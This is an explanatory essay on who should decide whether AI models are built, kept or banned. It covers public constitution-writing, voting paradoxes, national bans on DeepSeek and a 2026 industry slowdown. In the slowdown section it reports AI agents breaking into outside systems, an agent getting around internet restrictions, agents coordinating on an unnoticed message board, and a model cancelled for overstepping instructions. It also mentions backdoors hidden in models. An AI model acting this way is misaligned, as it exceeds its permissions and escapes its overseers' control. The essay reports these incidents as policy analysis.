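A developer can stop offering a model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. It also said it would interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research, safety and the possibility that models' welfare matters.

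The promise keeps retirement reversible, because a company that has the weights can put a model back on sale, as OpenAI did in August. But the promise doesn't give users the right to keep using the model. Storing the weights costs little, while running a model for the public takes computing power that the company could use for newer models.

A developer could let people keep a retired model by publishing its weights. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would have satisfied many of the protesters, but OpenAI would no longer have been able to replace a harmful version for everyone, as it did in about a day in April 2025.

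## Collective Constitutional AI: what the public has been asked to decide

Ratings and subscriptions give a say only to people who already use a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to help steer technology, asked a cross-section of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules they agreed on. Companies have since consulted many more people, but mostly about how a model should behave and hardly ever about whether anyone should build it.

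### How the public wrote a constitution

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. For each practice question, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then favours answers of that kind. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's list, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values.

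A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not in race, which its tools did not cover. The organisers admitted only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had also read news about it. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the filter was stricter than asking whether people had heard of ChatGPT, and it probably excluded many who knew little about AI but were already affected by it.

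Participants used Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. They marked short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.

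Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose the larger group made up two-thirds of the participants, and 95 per cent of it agreed with a statement, but only 30 per cent of the smaller group did. Then 73 per cent of all participants would have agreed with the statement, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285, far below the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers had set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

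*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the agreement percentages of the two groups the software found addresses that concern for those groups. It does little for a minority spread across both, such as people with a rare disability, because their objections would barely lower either percentage.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

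### What the public's rules changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities, and its principles more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The statement "AI should be an ordained minister" didn't get enough support to be included. The two groups of participants disagreed over whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so neither position was included.

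Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and language and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the standard model. The researchers also gave both models questions that leave out the information needed for an answer, to see whether their answers would rely on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability. People who tried both models found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a small, barely statistically significant difference on harm, whereas Anthropic had reported none.

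When the researchers gave both models questions from opinion surveys, the answers of the model trained on the public's principles matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well than the standard model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the publicly trained model had learned to be impartial and so declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to express political opinions less often than they do.

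In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites the lower bias as evidence that public input can make a model better. The experiment compared one set of principles with another, so it supports a narrower claim. If Anthropic's staff had written the same lines about disability, their model might have improved just as much. The researchers also had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

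### A chatbot taken for granted

The invitation to participants read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", so the decision to have a chatbot had been made before anyone voted. The principles were also phrased as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", so they could only cover how a model answers, not whether a company should stop training one.

The moderators even removed a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI. They would probably have had to remove a proposal to abandon the project too, since no wording of it could have guided the grader. This rule was reasonable for an experiment on training, but people who helped choose how the model should behave had not thereby agreed that it should be built.

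Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not cover public input into organisational or governance decisions, and worried that it could distract people from efforts to get such input.

### Consultations since 2023

In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but it did not replace that constitution with the public's. In January 2026 it published an entirely new constitution. It said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and did not mention a public vote.

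Anthropic has kept consulting people in other ways. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about what it would mean for a model to have good character. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. These exercises reached far more kinds of people than the 2023 experiment, but the participants had less control over the result. In 2023 a fixed scoring rule turned votes into principles, whereas Anthropic's staff decide what to take from an interview.

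OpenAI also asked the public about model behaviour. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 sensitive requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings matched about 80 per cent of the time, and most of the differences were in areas such as political and sexual content. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant.

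According to Landemore, Meta held online discussions about generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. The topics included whether chatbots should be open with users and how long companies should keep data.

### What a vote on existence would involve

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for points in an AI system's development where the public could take part. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The first decision on their list is authorisation, the decision about whether anyone should develop and deploy a system in a given setting.

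The simplest form would be a yes-or-no vote before development begins. But nobody knows at that stage what the finished system will do, so Bachmann and colleagues focus on a conditional yes, in which voters would agree on a few measurements and a binding threshold for each. The developer could deploy the system only if it met them. A second vote might be needed at the end, because people can disagree about whether a test result meets the threshold.

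Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based rules for setting thresholds because such rules limit the reward for exaggerating. Suppose five groups each name the largest share of test runs in which an AI agent may exceed its instructions, and they answer 0, 1, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. The average is 5.6 per cent, and the median, or middle answer, is 2. If the last group exaggerates and says 50, the average rises to 11.6 but the median stays at 2. Choosing the measurements is more like electing a committee, since each group will want at least one measurement that covers its own concern. Bachmann and colleagues know of no existing work on choosing measurements and thresholds together.

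OpenAI applied some standard like this when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions, but the company set the standard itself and did not publish it. Under a conditional authorisation, outsiders would have set the threshold and known in advance what result would stop the launch.

The scheme works best for a system with a single use, such as software that sorts job applications. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and Bachmann and colleagues would require a separate authorisation for each. A town could then keep a model out of its schools while a nearby hospital adopted it. These votes would not decide whether the model should exist, nor would they protect the town from a criminal who used it to attack the town's computers.

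### When majorities run in a circle

Even a single vote on a single model can go wrong when people have more than two options. Suppose 100 people must choose between releasing a model to everyone, restricting it to selected organisations and not building it.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **35 enthusiasts** | Release | Restrict | Do not build |
| **33 cautious voters** | Restrict | Do not build | Release |
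| **32 opponents of concentrated power** | Do not build | Release | Restrict |

The last group would prefer the model not to exist. If it must exist, they want everyone to have it, because they think the worst outcome is a powerful tool controlled by a few large companies.

Release beats restriction by 67 votes to 33, and restriction beats not building by 68 to 32, but not building beats release by 65 to 35. Each person has a consistent ranking, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

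Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If people first choose between release and restriction, release wins but then loses to "do not build". If they first choose between restriction and "do not build", restriction wins but then loses to release. If they first choose between "do not build" and release, "do not build" wins but then loses to restriction. If people voted only for their first choice, release would win, although 65 of the 100 would rather have no model than a released one.

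Pollsters would face the same problem. One firm could truthfully report that two-thirds of people prefer releasing a model to restricting it, while another could report, just as truthfully, that nearly two-thirds prefer not building it to releasing it. A company and its critics could each quote the figure that suited them.

The circle depends on the last group's dislike of restriction. If those 32 people made restriction their second choice, it would beat release by 65 to 35 and "do not build" by 68 to 32, and the order of the votes would not matter. An organiser can find out which situation applies only by asking people to rank all three options, because a yes-or-no question would not show their second choices.

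### A statement, a survey and an election

The best-known attempt to give the public a say over whether an AI system should be built at all came in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing such AI until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in".

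The second condition makes not building the default, so people who want to build must persuade the public. But the statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or whose buy-in is required. In the example above, a proposal to build the model and release it would lose to the ban, but a proposal to build it for selected organisations would pass comfortably. The sponsors of a referendum could therefore change the result by changing what they proposed to do with the model.

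Surveys show that people want someone to check AI companies, but provide less evidence about whether they want the companies to stop. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in late 2025 and published by Anthropic (2026), 71 per cent thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. Anthropic had an interest in the results, but these do not seem to favour it.

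Another question was what should happen to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest. Respondents could choose three answers. Legal liability for harm came first, with 47 per cent, while 27 per cent chose slowing development for safety. Support for a slowdown may be higher than 27 per cent, because someone who favours one might still have put three other measures ahead of it. The question's wording also assumes that development will continue.

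The survey gives a reason for caution about consultations that reach only a company's customers, such as Anthropic's interviews with Claude users. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were markedly less likely to say that development should slow or stop, though they supported government involvement about as much as everyone else.

AI was a major issue in the US elections of November 2026, which involved far more people than any survey. But a voter worried about electricity bills and another worried about human extinction could have backed the same candidate. Neither could vote on a particular model, and none of the bills before Congress would allow voters to do so.

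### Should those affected decide?

The democratic argument for asking the public is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. A developer's managers make such decisions about frontier models, but the people affected did not choose those managers and cannot remove them. On this view, the public should have a say in whether a model exists as well as in how it behaves.

It is hard to identify the voters under this principle, because who is affected depends on what they decide. Releasing a model that criminals use against a bank in Ghana affects the bank's customers, while never building it affects patients whose diseases it might have helped to cure. In YouGov's survey, 48 per cent of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. An organiser would have to invite nearly the whole world to include everyone the options might affect.

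AI also affects some people more than others. If everyone had an equal vote, many mildly interested people could overrule a smaller number who stand to lose their jobs. Bachmann and colleagues therefore doubt that anonymity, the rule that a voting system should ignore who cast each vote, suits AI. They also point out that a system that ignored everyone would satisfy this rule. But if some votes count for more, someone has to set the weights, and the researchers suggest leaving that to another democratic process, such as a council of citizens advised by experts.

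These difficulties weaken the case for a single world vote more than the case for giving the public some say. Landemore accepts that consulting an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. Her comparison works only if the excluded can later change the rules. Women eventually won votes in legislatures that could amend a constitution, but the company still controls any changes to its own constitution.

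*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions fairer but cannot justify Meta's having so much power over public speech. Similarly, a well-run consultation can improve a chatbot's rules without giving its developer any authority to decide whether to build the next chatbot.

### Citizens' assemblies and legislatures

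If neither a company nor a worldwide vote can settle the matter, a public body has to. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Landemore wants assemblies in every country, combined with referendums where possible and leading to a global assembly convened by the United Nations. Because this could take years, she would start with a quick worldwide consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, followed by online discussions between people.

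An assembly can represent a population better than a legislature in one sense, because it includes people who would never run for office. But those who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, and in an assembly of 100, a group making up 1 per cent of the population can expect only one member. Voters also cannot remove assembly members who decide badly, as they can with legislators.

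Assembly members can spend several weekends on one subject, while legislators divide their time among hundreds. But legislators have permanent staff, and some can see classified evidence. Much of what the US government knows about AI models' cyber abilities comes from a classified benchmark, so an assembly would have to rely on summaries from officials or developers, both of whom have a stake in what it decides.

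The biggest difference is who sets the agenda. Party leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and companies lobby those leaders and even draft bills for them. An assembly has less contact with lobbyists but usually answers a question someone else wrote. Under Landemore's plan, the first consultation would run on the developers' own products. She would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", which lets them answer "nothing", but a developer could easily drop those two words. The models that summarised the replies could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

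Neither body could vote on every model. Developers can release a new version within weeks, and an assembly might need that long to recruit its members and hear the evidence. An assembly could more usefully set the kind of thresholds that Bachmann and colleagues describe, which would apply to each new model until a later assembly revised them. A legislature would have to give the thresholds legal force.

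Ireland has successfully combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. Its parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider the constitutional ban on abortion, the assembly recommended change, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. A government could likewise reject or weaken the proposals of an assembly on AI unless a law stated, before the assembly met, what the government had to do with them.

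## DeepSeek: national bans on a model anyone can download

Governments usually stop a model by giving orders to the company that runs it. This works less well against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its main models. DeepSeek launched R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). Anyone could download R1's weights, but millions of people instead installed DeepSeek's free app, which sent their questions to the company's computers. Within weeks, regulators in several countries were acting against the app, mainly because of how it handled users' data.

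### What each government did

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered two DeepSeek companies to limit their processing of Italian users' data, with immediate effect. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) reports that the companies had claimed that they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. The authority called their reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and opened an investigation. The lawyer D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, describes the limit as definitive, meaning that it lasts until the authority or a court changes it.

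South Korea's privacy regulator negotiated with DeepSeek instead, and the company agreed to suspend downloads from the Korean app stores in mid-February 2025 while it improved its privacy protections, PBS News reported. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts sent to Volcano, ByteDance's cloud business, and to appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would count as an official order. Downloads resumed a few days later, after a break of about two months, according to The Sun. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

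EU law lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data keeps a comparable level of protection there. In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had not shown this for China, and in May 2025 asked it to correct the transfers or withdraw its apps. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to review the report but could decide whether to block the app, and it is unclear what they decided. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether anyone is ready for app stores to become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of such disputes.

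Other governments restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. Australia banned it from government devices, according to Fortune (2025), and South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the order took effect in July 2026 but became public only on 19 October, so outsiders could not read or question it for almost three months. Government contractors that find a DeepSeek product in their work must now report it within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Separate orders cover the military and the intelligence agencies.

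### What a ban can reach

A person can use DeepSeek's models in several ways, and a government has a different amount of control over each.

| Way of using the model | What a government can do |
|---|---|
| **New download of the app** | Have Apple and Google remove it from their stores |
| **App already on a phone, or the website** | Order DeepSeek to stop serving the country, or have internet providers block it |
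| **Another company's service that runs the weights** | Give orders to that company, if it operates in the country |
| **Government computer** | Tell its own staff to remove the model |
| **Copy on a private computer** | Punish any use it discovers, but not delete the copy |

The Korean suspension blocked only new downloads of the app. People who already had the app or used the website could keep using DeepSeek, and the regulator could only urge them not to enter personal information, Asia Business Daily reported in *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

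The privacy measures concerned data going to China, and a copy of R1 on a company's own servers doesn't need to send any there. It would therefore be unfair to call the measures failures just because R1 is still available. The American order goes further and also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, wherever those products run.

A bill in Congress would extend similar restrictions to every Chinese developer. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The House sent the bill to its oversight committee. In November the Republican chairs of two other House committees recommended going further by removing Chinese models from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

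Such rules are hard to apply because buyers can't always tell which model is inside a product. The chairs' investigation found that Chinese models were widespread in the American economy but difficult to track, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, for example, built the main model in its popular coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

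Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned that a ban on private use could also conflict with the First Amendment, since the models are freely available online. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that he and another analyst preferred purchasing rules and the publication of findings about security risks.

DeepSeek cannot recall its models either. In April 2026 it published preview weights of V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share them. On 10 September it released a newer model, V4.1-Flash, also with open weights, and announced that its own service would start sending all V4-Pro requests to the new model on 14 September. Customers of that service lost V4-Pro, but anyone who had the weights could keep running it. The EU has the power to have a model withdrawn, but people who already had the weights could likewise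 keep running it.

Even so, few individuals own computers that could run V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Most users of the largest open models probably depend on hosting companies, which a government can find. Governments have less control over smaller models, which run on ordinary hardware.

### One willing developer is enough

Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help attackers break into hospitals. If nine keep the weights private and the tenth publishes them, attackers can use that model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, because in a large enough group somebody will probably make an honest mistake.

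Suppose that releasing the model is unsafe, and that each of the ten developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 65 per cent. With twenty developers it would be 88 per cent. To bring the risk for ten developers down to 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its chance of error to about 1 per cent.

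Real developers do not judge independently, because they read the same research and often run the same tests. If all ten relied on a single test and always reached the same answer, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10 per cent. If they gave the same answer for this reason half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 38 per cent. But dependence can also increase the risk. A company that sees its rivals hold back may be more likely to release its own model to win their customers. The chance of a wrongful release could then exceed the 65 per cent that applies when all ten judge independently.

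Chinese developers' decisions are also less independent of one another because they share a government. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of leading models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The draft would also ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

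Developers became more cautious within weeks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' offensive cyber abilities. The draft may not have caused every change, since Chinese officials had been signalling concern about AI's risks in other ways.

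The draft rules would exempt technology already in the public domain, since publication cannot be reversed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The rules, which are meant to slow releases, could therefore bring some forward.

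Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that someone in this position should treat other people's restraint as evidence of danger. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. One developer thinks the model is safe, and two others, judging separately, think it is dangerous. The odds are then 9 to 1 that it is dangerous, so the first developer should hold it back despite its own test results. In practice the others' restraint is weaker evidence, because companies also keep weights private to protect their revenue.

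### How much time withholding buys

A company that withholds its model mainly gains time if another developer will eventually publish something similar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, and Mozilla's estimate was close to that. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

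If open models lagged by four months, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview in early August. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June would have had roughly nine weeks to find and fix flaws in their systems. Anthropic forecast that other developers would take at least six months to catch up, which would have given those organisations at least four months. The value of withholding a model therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer gives defenders access to it.

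The four-month figure describes general performance, and a particular ability could take longer to spread. ChinaTalk estimated in October that no Chinese model had been trained with more than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the draft's threshold, so abilities that need very large training runs may reach Chinese models later. Withholding a model may itself lengthen the lag, because rivals can distill a model only if they can query it.

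Dangerous abilities could also spread sooner. Andrew Garbarino, one of the House chairs behind the November report, was alarmed by reports that a Chinese open-weight model had matched leading American systems at finding software vulnerabilities. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but someone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. An attacker may therefore get more help from such a model, even if it is less capable than one that refuses.

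Attackers also don't need to wait for open models to reach the frontier. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This doesn't show how much the model helped, or whether the hackers could have carried out the attacks with other tools.

### The case for open weights

Users can benefit when nobody can take a model back. Legion LegalTech lost the model behind its platform when the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline. If the company had built on open weights and run them itself, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would not have affected it. Shivam (2026) adds in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights can give businesses more control over their data and costs. A hospital that runs the model itself can keep patients'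 records on its own computers, which also answers the European regulators' main complaint about DeepSeek's app.

Open weights also let outsiders examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and publish what they find without asking its developer. Researchers who want the same access to a closed model need an agreement like the ones OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, thinks such study has limited value. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he warned that Chinese open models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". He is right that testers could miss a hidden behaviour that only one rare phrase triggers. But a closed model could also contain a backdoor, and outsiders would be less likely to find it. His warning is a good reason to keep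 poorly understood models, open or closed, out of sensitive government systems. Cotton wants the United States to support its own open models.

The harder objection is that faults become permanent too. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a criminal has good reason to keep the old one. Developers therefore have to take most precautions before publication. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Such reviews and warnings give defenders some time to make repairs, and users still get a model that nobody can switch off.

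## The 2026 attempt by developers to slow down together

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It no longer commits to pausing unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

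Every other developer can reason the same way. Less than seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down together.

### Why waiting alone doesn't pay

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a powerful model that needs two more months of safety work. Each must decide whether to wait or release now. In the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

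| | **B waits** | **B releases** |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting too, or 4 by releasing and winning some of B's customers. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. They both release and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

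The result assumes that the developers choose only once, that nobody punishes an early release, and that each company values getting ahead more than avoiding the danger its unfinished model creates. Waiting can become stable if any of these conditions changes.

A regulator could fine any developer that releases early. If the fine lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5 points, releasing alone is worth 2.5 and releasing together is worth 0.5 to each, so both developers do better by waiting.

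A developer might also fear its own model. Suppose the danger reduces the value of releasing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the other numbers stay the same. A would then wait if it expected B to wait (3 against 2.5), but would still release if it expected B to release (2 against 1). Both waiting and both releasing are now stable, and which one happens depends on whether the developers trust each other to wait.

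Finally, the same companies may face the choice again with every new model. Each could wait until the other releases early, then release early in every later round. A developer that breaks this arrangement gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round. If *p* is the probability of another round, waiting is at least as good as breaking the arrangement when 3/(1 − *p*) is at least 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). This requires *p* to be at least 50 per cent, or about 71 per cent if a breach stays hidden for one extra round. The arrangement is therefore more stable when companies can detect cheating quickly. It could collapse if one company expected its AI to build much better AI and put the company permanently ahead, because its rivals would have no later round in which to retaliate.

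### The July letter and the summer's pauses

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Reece (2026) quotes their warning that society may need "the option to buy time". More than 1,000 people signed, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Because they wanted the ability to slow down later, a company could agree with them without delaying anything.

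That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi writes that many people became far more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI had trained models for months while its agents shared a message board the company had not noticed.

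Both companies then interrupted some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

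Each company chose when to stop and restart, and neither made its pause conditional on what a rival did. The pauses show that a developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks after an accident, but they provide little evidence that it would stop for longer, or before an accident, while competitors continued.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could happen too fast for people to understand the results. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults as those seen at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

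Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models give them plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
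2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

In the repeated game above, the evaluators would make a breach harder to hide, but they would not slow anyone down without the second and third steps.

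Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to bring in embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse any specific policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model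 to build its successor.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

President Trump refused to slow development. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Some members of Congress who want safeguards also opposed slowing down. According to MeriTalk, the Republican Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Ted Lieu both said in October that slowing AI was not an option, and Guthrie argued that China would not stop.

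Amodei's plan also made agreement with China harder, because it combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The state newspaper China Daily replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026).

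### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic had taken further steps to slow down. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. According to Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developer intends. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

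Anthropic also began testing a way to slow its own development. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use the model for research on making future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. His other proposals include requiring tests and audits and letting officials block training and internal use as well as release.

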